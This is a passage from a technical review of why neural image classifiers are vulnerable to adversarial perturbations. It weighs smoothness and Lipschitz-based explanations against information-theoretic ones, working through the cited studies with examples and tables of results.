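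Models can be vulnerable without superposition. The linear MNIST classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues had no hidden layer in which to superpose features, yet small perturbations still fooled them. Nakkiran used images that are either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, so there is only one feature to learn, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this data. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of the images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, before its output varied sharply enough to fit the mislabelled images.

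## The view that classifiers and their features change too sharply

Nakkiran's ResNet-18 lost its robustness as its output became steep enough to fit the mislabelled black and white images. Many researchers think the same problem affects classifiers in general. In their view, a classifier's output or intermediate features change too much over short distances, and an attacker only has to find the direction of fastest change.

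The literature uses "smooth" for four different things. A classifier's output is smooth if its scores change slowly as the input changes, and its features are smooth if the outputs of an inner layer change slowly. A decision boundary is smooth if it bends little. A perturbation is smooth if neighbouring pixels in it have similar values. One kind of smoothness does not imply another. The three-dimensional classifier with score $x_1+20x_3$ has a flat boundary but a steep score. A linear classifier whose weights alternate in sign from pixel to pixel can have an arbitrarily gentle slope, but the most effective perturbation against it is a checkerboard, which is not smooth.

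How a perturbation looks also depends on how the attacker measures its size. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine image architectures under the norms $(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $p$ between 1 and 2. For each norm they set the perturbation budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its usual value. They measured a perturbation's smoothness by how little it changed when they blurred it or filtered out fine detail, and by how well linear extrapolation from neighbouring pixels predicted each pixel. Smoothness rose with $p$ up to about $p = 1.4$, then levelled off. The networks stayed the same while the norm varied, so a noisy-looking perturbation is poor evidence that a network's output is rough.

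### Slope, margin and the safe radius

The local Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ at an input $x$ is the most that $g$ can change per unit of distance within a radius $r$:

$$L_x(r)=\sup_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{|g(x')-g(x)|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

Suppose a classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$ and returns the class with the highest score. If it is right at $x$, the true class $y$ leads every other class $j$ by $f_y(x)-f_j(x)$. The smallest of these leads is the margin. Let $L_j$ be the local Lipschitz constant of the lead over class $j$. Moving a distance $t\le r$ lowers that lead by at most $L_j t$, so class $j$ can't overtake while $t$ is less than the lead divided by $L_j$. No perturbation shorter than

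$$R=\min\Big(r,\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}\Big)$$

can change the answer, which makes $R$ a safe radius.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, in which the norm used to measure the perturbation determines the norm that must be used for the slope. If the perturbation is limited in the 2-norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest 2-norm of the gradient in the neighbourhood. If it is limited in the ∞-norm, the constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

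The score $x_1+20x_3$ has gradient $(1,0,20)$ everywhere, with a 2-norm of about 20.02. At $(1,0,0)$ the margin is 1, so the safe radius $R$ is 1/20.02, or about 0.05. In the ∞-norm the Lipschitz constant is 21 and the radius is about 0.048. Both radii are exact because the score is linear. For a curved function the nearest error may be much further away than $R$, for instance if the output is steep only in directions that increase the margin.

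Neither the slope nor the margin means much without the other. Multiplying all scores by 100 makes a classifier 100 times steeper without changing any of its answers. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier's local Lipschitz constant at a point can be arbitrarily large even when its margin there is arbitrarily large and its loss arbitrarily small. For example, with the score $x_1+1000x_3$, the input $(5,0,0)$ has a margin of 5 and a loss of 0.007, but a change of size 0.005 can cause an error.

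The argument also works in reverse. If a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ changes the answer, the predicted class's lead over some other class has fallen to zero or below within that distance, so the slope of that lead must somewhere be at least the margin divided by $\epsilon$. The output is therefore steep relative to its margin near every adversarial example, whatever the cause. This makes the view almost true by definition as a description. For it to explain adversarial examples, its supporters have to show that accurate classifiers could be smoother than the ones we train, and that making them smoother would make them robust.

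The exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is hard to find. It can instead be bounded over all possible inputs, but this can fail badly in networks with batch normalization, a standard component that rescales each quantity a layer computes to have the same spread across a batch of inputs. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the constant of such a network can grow exponentially with depth, even if the layers are linear and no layer's weights can lengthen a vector. Without normalization, the same layers could not increase the distance between any two inputs. If the constant doubled with each layer, 50 layers would divide the safe radius by about $10^{15}$. This is a worst case over all inputs and doesn't measure how steep a network is near real images.

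### Is there room for a smooth classifier?

If images of cats and dogs lay very close together, the output of any accurate classifier would have to change sharply between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether different classes are that close in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call data $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. An attacker who can move each input by less than $r$ then cannot bring inputs from two classes to the same point.

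They measured the ∞-norm distance from each image to the closest training image of a different class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Collection | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of a different class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
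| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget. To get the SVHN figure, Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 training images, two of which were the same picture with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

They then prove that separated data always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all natural inputs of class $i$, and define

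$$f_i(x)=\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big).$$

The classifier returns the class with the smallest $f_i$, which is the class with the nearest natural input. Moving $x$ by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any set by at most $t$, so each $f_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. At a natural input of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_j$ is at least 2. After a move shorter than $r$, $f_y$ is below 1 and every other $f_j$ is above 1, so the classifier still returns $y$. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% for any perturbation budget below $r$.

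In the three-dimensional example, suppose that $x_1$ is always 1 or −1 and $x_3$ is always 0. The classes are 2 apart, so $r=1$, and choosing the nearer class means returning the sign of $x_1$. The classifier given by the theorem is therefore the one with the coefficient of 20 replaced by 0. The theorem guarantees much less in the variant where $x_3$ is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. The classes then come within 0.02 of each other, so $r$ is only 0.01, half the budget that forced a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues conclude from their measurements that image classification involves no such unavoidable trade-off.

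Their conclusion depends on how well a sample represents the whole distribution. In high dimensions, samples can make classes look much further apart than they are. For example, the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart in 500 dimensions, but with 10,000 random points from each, the closest pair from different spheres would typically be about 1.4 apart. Separation in the ∞-norm is also easy to achieve, since a single colour value that differs by 54 steps out of 255 is enough to put two CIFAR-10 images 0.212 apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may come closer together in an infinite sample. They argue that these closer pairs must be rare, because the test sets contain none, and that high robust accuracy on those test sets should therefore be possible.

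### How steep are trained networks?

Yang and colleagues also measured the smoothness of networks trained in different ways. For each test image, they searched the attack budget for the point $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x-x'\|_\infty},$$

the total change in the outputs divided by the largest change to any single input value. They averaged the result over the test set. Besides adversarial training, they tried penalising the loss gradient (gradient regularisation), penalising departures from a straight line near each image (local linearity), and TRADES, a method that penalises any difference between the outputs for an image and for its attacked copy. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the TRADES penalty.

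| Training | CIFAR-10: constant | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% | 32,229 | 7.89% |
| Local linearity | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% | 4,796 | 52.62% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% | 887 | 62.14% |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 2,145 | 79.90% |
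| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% | 288 | 82.25% |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 201 | 82.13% |

The ordinary networks are by far the steepest and the least robust, as the view predicts. Among the others, steepness and robustness are only loosely related. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with $\beta=1$ produced almost the same constant, but the TRADES network was twice as robust. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained with TRADES at the same $\beta$ was more than twice as steep as the one trained with gradient regularisation, yet its robust accuracy was much higher. We should expect this when constants are compared without margins, since a network can lower its constant just by scaling down all its scores. The robust accuracies come from a ten-step attack, and a stronger one would probably reduce them.

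Too much smoothness can also reduce accuracy. On MNIST, a small network had a Lipschitz constant of 8.84 and 97.21% robust accuracy after adversarial training. Training with TRADES at $\beta=6$ instead lowered the constant to 2.87, but robust accuracy fell to 93.68% and ordinary accuracy fell from 99.31% to 97.54%. In the extreme case, a function that gives every input the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of zero. No attack can change its answer, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%.

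Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining failure to poor generalisation. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted the attack on about 93% of the training images, compared with 43.51% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, lowered the Lipschitz constant of the TRADES network with $\beta=6$ from 13.05 to 8.13 and raised its robust accuracy to 52.32%. With plain adversarial training, dropout slightly raised the CIFAR-10 network's constant and did not improve its robustness.

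### Smoothing the features

A classifier's final scores depend on the task, but many systems share the same encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of features. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, make the encoder itself smooth by averaging its features over random noise. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of an image, scaled to length 1, the smoothed encoder returns

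$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+z)].$$

They compare features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The guarantee depends on how well the original encoder withstands noise, which they express as a number between 0 and 1:

$$\hat S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb E_z\big[\cos\big(f(x+z),f(x)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Whenever $\Phi^{-1}(\hat S(x))>\epsilon/\sigma$, every attacked image $x'$ within a 2-norm distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ satisfies

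$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat S(x)\big)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\Big)-1 .$$

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Fix the clean feature vector $f(x)$ and rate every input from 0 to 1 by how well its own features agree with it. The average rating over noisy copies of $x$ is $\hat S(x)$.
2. Centre the noise on $x'$ instead. If $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds of noise overlap heavily, so the average rating can't change much. By a known result about normal noise, it falls by at most $\epsilon/\sigma$ on the scale of standard deviations that $\Phi^{-1}$ provides.
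3. Convert the rating back to a cosine. The averaged feature vector has length at most 1, and dividing by that length can only raise a positive value.

For example, suppose the average cosine is 0.8 under noise with $\sigma=0.5$. Then $\hat S=0.9$, and the guaranteed cosine is 0.57 for attacks of length 0.25 and 0.22 for attacks of length 0.5.

Noise changes the outputs of ordinary encoders a lot. Some detectors of adversarial inputs exploit this instability, but it also weakens the encoders' guarantees. Xia and colleagues therefore added a small denoising network before the encoder and a small correcting network after it, without changing the encoder itself. They tested 2,500 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. For CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images with captions, the average radius within which the cosine similarity is guaranteed to stay above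 0.5 rose from 0.101 to 0.455. For EVA-CLIP, a related encoder, it rose from 0.009 to 0.363.

These radii are small for photographs. Spread evenly over 150,528 values that run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.455 is about 0.3 of a single step on the 255-step scale. Changing every value by 8/255 would move the image by about 12.2. Actual attacks had to change the image by more than the guaranteed radius. With CLIP, a strong attack of length 2 pushed the cosine below 0.5 for only 2% of the images, but one of length 8 did so for 94.6%.

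A simple classifier on top of the smoothed CLIP features was about 86% accurate even under attacks of length 16. That figure is probably too favourable, because the attack was designed to move the features away from their original direction, which it did almost every time, and not towards another class.

Xia and colleagues also used the smoothed encoder to protect LLaVA, a language model that takes images as input, and asked it to classify 500 photographs. Without smoothing, an attack with an ∞-norm budget of 16/255 reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 8.2%. With smoothing, accuracy under attack was 84.8%. The attacks kept their original settings, so one designed for the smoothed encoder might reduce accuracy further.

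In the same test, an adversarially trained encoder kept its features closer to the clean ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.731 against 0.590, but its accuracy under attack was only 67.4%. How many answers change therefore depends on both how far the features move and whether they move towards another class. Similarly, a steep score does no harm if it rises in favour of the right answer. Because the denoiser cleans the image before the encoder processes it, the gain in accuracy can't all be attributed to smoother features.

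### The shape of the decision boundary

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class. For each image they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then repeatedly for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to all those already found, until they had 50. They did this for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, and repeated the measurements on a larger architecture.

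The table shows accuracy when an attacker may move only along the first or only along the tenth of these directions.

| Length (2-norm) | Ordinary, first direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
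| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

The ordinary network is almost as vulnerable along the tenth direction as along the first. This could not happen if the class scores were linear near the image. Ten linear scores would produce nine flat boundaries, one between the true class and each other class. Each new direction in the search would account for one boundary, so a tenth direction at right angles to the first nine would run parallel to all the boundaries and could not cross any of them. The boundary must therefore bend, and the near-linearity that Shamir and colleagues relied on can hold only over very short distances.

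Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions within the space spanned by the first $n$ perturbations, for $n$ up to 50. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly with $n$. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated points, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, and do not come from thin spikes in the boundary. The published distances exclude directions in which the boundary lay beyond the permitted pixel values, which were up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network, so the typical distance is probably greater than the published one. Fifty directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072 in the full space, which is why random noise can still miss these regions almost every time.

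For 50 of the images, they also measured the boundary's curvature, which is how sharply it bends in each direction along it. The boundary bent far more within the space of short perturbations than in random directions. Adversarial training flattened the boundary and moved it away from the images. The training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy.

This doesn't show that curvature causes the vulnerability. The boundary of $x_1+20x_3$ is flat, yet it passes 0.05 from the data. Adversarial training changed distance and curvature together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

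### Changes that a classifier ignores

A smoothness requirement addresses only classifiers that change too sharply. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studies the opposite failure, called excessive invariance, in which an image changes enough to alter its true label but the network's output stays the same. One classifier can have both faults. For example, the score $x_1+20x_3$ is 1 at both $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0.1)$, although the true label is positive at the first point and negative at the second.

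To find such cases in images, they built a network that can run backwards. It turns an image into a list of as many numbers as the image contains, uses the first few as class scores and ignores the rest. They combined the scores of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse, which produced a new image with exactly the scores of the first. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the new images looked like the second image. Almost any image content could therefore receive any set of scores, even though the network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18. An attack on an ordinary ResNet-152 gave similar results, with scores that matched approximately.

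A low Lipschitz constant does not prevent these images, and smoothing too widely creates them, although they are not adversarial examples in the sense of a small change that preserves the label. If two natural inputs of different classes are $2r$ apart, a classifier whose output stays constant out to a distance greater than $r$ around each input must misclassify one of them.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, which does not push a network to use every feature that identifies a class once a few are enough. In one experiment, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, and the pixel's position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on digits with the pixel, but its error rate was 73.80% when they removed the pixel. The reversible network had an error rate of 57.09% without the pixel. Adding a loss term that penalised any information about the class in the ignored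 numbers reduced this to 34.73%.

### Smooth networks that fail on new images

Yang and colleagues prove that a smooth, accurate classifier exists, but their construction uses the complete set of natural inputs of each class, which no one has. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how hard it can be to learn such a classifier from examples, even when one exists. For any number $n$ of training examples, they construct a family of problems whose inputs have $d=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+7$ coordinates. The first $d-1$ are each 1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function $\phi$ of them. The last coordinate is $\delta\phi$, for some tiny $\delta$, so its sign always equals the label.

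An accurate classifier is trivial to learn, because the last coordinate reveals the label. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate and looks up $\phi$ is also perfectly robust. The classes are at least 2 apart, so the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies with $r=1$. But an attacker can set the last coordinate to 0, so a learner must know $\phi$ to be robust. With 50,000 examples, $d$ is 23 and $\phi$ has an unrelated value at each of about 4.2 million combinations of the other coordinates. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and any learner can only guess on the rest. Averaged over the family, no learning algorithm reaches 51% robust accuracy.

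Natural images are surely less arbitrary than that, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the problem in CIFAR-10. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose design ensures that the output vector never moves further than the input does. The difference between two scores can then change by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the perturbation, so an image with a margin above $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$ is guaranteed to withstand any perturbation of length up to $\epsilon$. One such network had this guarantee for nearly all training images at a 2-norm budget of 1, but did much worse on test images at every budget. A smooth network could therefore fit the training data, but it generalised poorly. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to guaranteed robust accuracy at a budget of 36/255.

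They also looked in CIFAR-10 for a counterpart to the tiny last coordinate. After they removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. With only the top 16 directions, an ordinary network fitted at least 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of the test images correctly. On images that combined those 16 directions with the low-variance ones, ordinary training gave 86% accuracy, and a 1-Lipschitz network reached 35% robust accuracy.

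Ilyas and colleagues call faint directions that predict the class non-robust features. A classifier that relies on them has to be steep, because it must turn a small difference in the input into a clear difference in its scores. This is why the coefficient was more than 100 in the example with $x_3=\pm0.01$. At least part of the steepness of ordinary networks may therefore result from the patterns they use, rather than being a separate cause of their errors.

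## The view that information measures explain the vulnerability

Relying on a faint direction helps a classifier only if that direction predicts the label. Information theory can measure how much one quantity reveals about another, and several researchers have used it to explain adversarial examples. They disagree about whether networks keep too much information or too little.

### Entropy, mutual information and the bottleneck

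The entropy of a random variable $Y$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. With natural logarithms it is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits. Two equally likely labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and ten have 3.32 bits. The mutual information of $X$ and $Y$ is

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. It is zero if the two are independent.

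In the example with score $x_1+20x_3$, suppose the two classes are equally likely. The sign of $x_1$ gives the label, so $x_1$ carries the full bit of information about it. Natural data always have $x_3=0$, so $x_3$ has no entropy and carries no information about the label. Yet a change in $x_3$ shifts the classifier's score 20 times as much as an equal change in $x_1$.

Measuring information on natural data can't reveal this dependence. The score equals $x_1$ on every natural input, so replacing the coefficient of 20 with 0 doesn't change any entropy or mutual information, even though it makes the classifier much more robust.

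The same problem affects the information bottleneck, a principle for choosing a representation $Z$ of the input: keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. In practice this means minimising

$$I(X;Z)-\lambda\,I(Z;Y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the value of predictive information. The sign of $x_1+20x_3$ is an ideal bottleneck on natural data, because it keeps one bit about the input and that bit is the label. It is also fragile.

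Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a classifier interprets its input correctly. In the variant where $x_3$ is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, $x_3$ carries 1 bit about the label and $x_1$ only 0.28 bits. If an attacker flips the sign of $x_3$ on every input, a classifier that relies on it is wrong every time. But the flipped $x_3$ still carries 1 bit, since anyone who knew about the flip could recover the label. To destroy that information, the attacker would have to set $x_3$ to 0.

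### Redundancy as irrelevant input

*One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) attributes adversarial vulnerability to irrelevant information that a network fails to discard. The paper starts with a small network that checks whether two binary inputs are equal. It then adds a third binary input, irrelevant to the answer, connected by two weights that can each be −1, 0 or 1. Of the nine combinations, only the one with both weights at zero made no errors.

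A more general version of this view treats an image as a message that has passed through a noisy channel. The image contains a pattern that determines the label, mixed with irrelevant bits that the classifier must erase. During training, the classifier learns to erase the irrelevant bits found in natural images, but an attacker adds others that it has not learned to erase. Networks trained on similar data should learn to erase the same bits, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

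Their formal definition concerns the features $T(X)$ on which a classifier bases its decision. The features are sufficient if they keep all the information about the label, so that $I(T(X);Y)=I(X;Y)$. Among all sufficient features, the minimal ones, $T^{\min}(X)$, have the lowest entropy. Redundancy is the excess over that minimum:

$$R=H\big(T(X)\big)-H\big(T^{\min}(X)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that if the features are sufficient and adversarial examples exist, then $R$ is greater than zero. They construct new features by giving each adversarial input the features of a natural one. This merges some feature values, which lowers the entropy, so the original features were not minimal.

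However, the entropy falls only if adversarial inputs have a positive probability in the data, and in the three-dimensional example their probability is zero. The sign of $x_1+20x_3$ is sufficient in that example and has the lowest possible entropy, 1 bit, yet adversarial examples exist. Adversarial examples therefore don't require redundancy in this sense when attacks move inputs to places where natural data never occur, which is the main case that the off-manifold view is meant to explain.

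Their measurements test the related claim that attacked inputs are more complex than natural ones. The table gives the estimated entropy of the images and their average size after lossy compression. The attacks are a single gradient step and two methods that search for very small perturbations, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

| Images | MNIST: entropy | MNIST: compressed size (bytes) | CIFAR-10: entropy | CIFAR-10: compressed size (bytes) |
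|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.741 | 431.40 | 9.595 | 741.36 |
| Single gradient step | 2.488 | 503.54 | 9.937 | 872.40 |
| DeepFool | 4.844 | 510.41 | 9.675 | 743.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4.094 | 437.27 | 9.621 | 741.56 |

Every attack raised both measures, but on CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner attack added only 0.2 bytes to an average of 741. A perturbation can evidently fool a network while adding almost no complexity. Entropy increases much more on MNIST, whose digits have plain backgrounds that any speckle makes more complex. Random noise, which is usually harmless, would have the same effect.

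For text, Wang and colleagues measured entropy only in the words that an attack changed, before and after the change. It rose from 4.56 bits per character to between 4.63 and 4.70 for film reviews, and from 4.95 to between 5.03 and 5.20 for news stories. This may only mean that the attacks substituted rarer words.

Two other experiments fit the account better. Networks needed more weights to memorise attacked MNIST digits than natural ones. The entropy of networks' last-layer features on attacked images also fell as retraining on such images made the networks more robust. But the smoothness view also predicts the second result, because features that change less under attack should vary less across attacked images.

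### Redundancy as repeated evidence

Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that redundancy protects. Their attacker does not target any particular classifier. Given a quantity of interest $U$ and data $X$ that depend on it, the attacker chooses a perturbation $E$ to solve

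$$\min\; I(U;\,X+E)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \mathbb E\,\|E\|_2^2\le D .$$

Such an attack transfers by construction, since no classifier can use information that is no longer there.

They solve the problem for normally distributed data. Suppose that $U$ has variance 1 and the data consist of $n$ exact copies of it. Their theorem then gives the least information that an attacker can leave as

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac nD\ \text{bits},$$

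as long as $D$ is at most $n$. With one copy, a budget of $D=1$ removes everything. With 100 copies, the same budget leaves 3.3 bits, and independent random noise of the same total size would leave 6.6.

This protection depends on how we measure the attack. Yi and colleagues fix the total squared length of the perturbation, so the attacker can change each copy less as the number of copies grows. The usual ∞-norm limit allows the same change to every pixel value. If the attacker may change each copy by a typical amount $\epsilon$, then $D=n\epsilon^2$ and the formula gives $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits, regardless of the number of copies.

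Yi and colleagues take their result as support for what they call the feature compression hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a network learns just enough features to classify natural data and ignores other evidence for the same label. An attacker would then need to change only the few features the network uses. Their experiments for this result were calculations with simple distributions, so they did not test whether trained networks ignore evidence in this way.

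Wang and colleagues use "redundancy" to mean information unrelated to the label, such as the third input of the equality checker, while Yi and colleagues use it to mean repeated information about the label. Both could be right, and a classifier could follow both pieces of advice by averaging all the copies and ignoring everything else. To change the average of 100 copies by 1, an attacker has to change every copy by 1. If the classifier reads a single copy, the attacker only has to change that one. Entropy can't distinguish these two classifiers, because on natural data the average and the single copy are the same number.

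### Information that survives an attack

Mutual information is an average over the data, so rare errors barely affect it. With two equally likely classes, a classifier that errs on one input in a million loses about 0.00002 of the 1 bit of information about the label. Almost every input can still be close to a misclassified one, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with data on concentric spheres.

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, therefore measure information after the worst attack. Let $g$ be a representation, meaning any function that turns an input into a list of features. The attacker may move every input by up to $\epsilon$, which changes the population from $X$ to $X'$. The representation vulnerability is the most information that the attacker can remove:

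$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)=\sup_{X'}\big[\,I(X;g(X))-I(X';g(X'))\,\big].$$

(They define the permitted populations by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which requires some way of matching $X$ to $X'$ that moves no input further than $\epsilon$.)

They prove that if all labels in a set $\mathcal Y$ are equally likely, every classifier $h$ that uses the representation satisfies

$$\text{adversarial risk}\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(X;g(X))-\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)+\log 2}{\log|\mathcal Y|},$$

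where adversarial risk is the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error. The bound has the form of Fano's inequality, a standard result that links uncertainty to error:

1. The attacker chooses the population $X'$ that leaves the least information, $I_{\min}=I(X;g(X))-\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g)$.
2. The features can't reveal more about the label than they reveal about the whole input, so at least $\log|\mathcal Y|-I_{\min}$ of uncertainty about the label remains.
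3. By Fano's inequality, a classifier with error rate $e$ leaves at most $\log 2+e\log|\mathcal Y|$ of uncertainty. Combining this with the previous step gives the bound.

With 10 equally likely classes and 1 bit of information left after the worst attack, the bound is $1-(1+1)/3.32$, so the adversarial risk is at least about 40%. With no information left, the bound is about 70%, although a classifier that could only guess would be wrong 90% of the time. For two classes the bound is never above zero, so it can't show that the three-dimensional classifier is vulnerable.

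A high value of $I_{\min}$ does not guarantee robustness either, because the information may concern anything in the image, not just its class. A representation that copies the image keeps all of its information, but a classifier that uses this representation can still be fragile.

Vulnerability and robustness are closely linked in a simple case that Zhu and colleagues consider, with two normally distributed classes and a representation that is the sign of a linear score. If an attack adds $G$ to the error rate, the vulnerability in bits lies between $1-H_2(\tfrac12-\tfrac G2)$ and $1-H_2(\tfrac12-G)$, where $H_2(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. (The published theorem swaps these limits.) For $G=0.4$, the limits are 0.12 and 0.53 bits. The two quantities still describe different attacks, because the attacker removes the most information by pushing every input towards the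 same answer but causes the most errors by pushing each class towards the other.

The CIFAR-10 experiments estimated information with MINE, which trains a neural network to score true pairs of input and output higher than random pairings. Networks with lower estimated vulnerability lost less accuracy under attack. For ordinary networks, estimated information after the attack was near zero, which limits robust accuracy to about 30%, and measured robust accuracy was near zero. For adversarially trained networks, the limits were about 75% and measured robust accuracies were about 50%.

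However, these estimates are too low. The highest estimate for an ordinary network without an attack was about 1.25 nats. The same formula would then limit accuracy on unaltered images to 84%, but the team's simple network reached 86%. The limits on robust accuracy may therefore be too low as well.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a representation, without labels, to keep as much information as possible under attack. An ordinary classifier on top of it had 14.06% robust accuracy, compared with 0.22% on a representation trained to keep information without an attack. An adversarially trained classifier had 31.52% on the first representation and 15.08% on the second. Full adversarial training with labels gave the same architecture 40.50%. The method improves robustness, but it also trains on attacked images, so the gain might not come from the information measure.

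### What the estimates measure

The mutual information between an input and its features is not useful for most networks. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) explain in *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* that it is infinite if the inputs and features are continuous and the network is deterministic. The input then determines the features exactly, and specifying continuous values exactly takes infinitely many bits. Stored images have finitely many possible values, so for them the mutual information is finite and equals the entropy of the features. But if no two images produce exactly the same features, this equals the entropy of the images and doesn't depend on the network.

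Researchers sort the features into bins or add noise to them to get finite values that depend on the network. Zhang and colleagues show that the result then depends on the distances between features. For example, the estimate for five inputs is 0.97 bits if the features of three fall into one bin and those of the other two into another, but 2.32 bits if each input falls into its own bin. With the 5,000 inputs they used, the estimate can't exceed 12.3 bits. Multiplying all features by 10 can raise the estimate by spreading them over more bins, although it adds no information.

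This problem also underlies a dispute about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that during training a network first gains information about the label, then compresses its features by discarding information about the input. They estimated information by sorting the features into 30 bins between −1 and 1. As Zhang and colleagues recount, Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that compression depends mainly on the activation function, the nonlinear step applied within each layer. Functions such as tanh level off at −1 and 1, so growing weights push more features into the outermost bins. Estimated information then falls even if the network has not learned to discard anything irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues saw almost no compression phase in their own networks, with or without adversarial training.

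Their main comparison covered networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, another collection of photographs. Estimated information followed nearly the same course during training for natural and attacked images. Adversarially trained networks ended up with less information about both the input and the label than ordinary ones. This could simply mean that their features lie closer together, as the smoothness view predicts. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues instead found more information in robust networks, with up to 1.75 nats in the final layer, compared with up to 1.25 in ordinary networks. The two teams used different estimators, which may explain the disagreement.

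Zhang and colleagues also distorted the images. Shuffling patches of them, which mainly destroys shape, reduced the information in the last layer of adversarially trained networks. Extreme colour saturation, which mainly destroys texture, had little effect on it. Ordinary networks were more sensitive to texture. They suggest that adversarial perturbations contain texture from other classes, which is a more specific version of the claim that perturbations use real patterns in the data.

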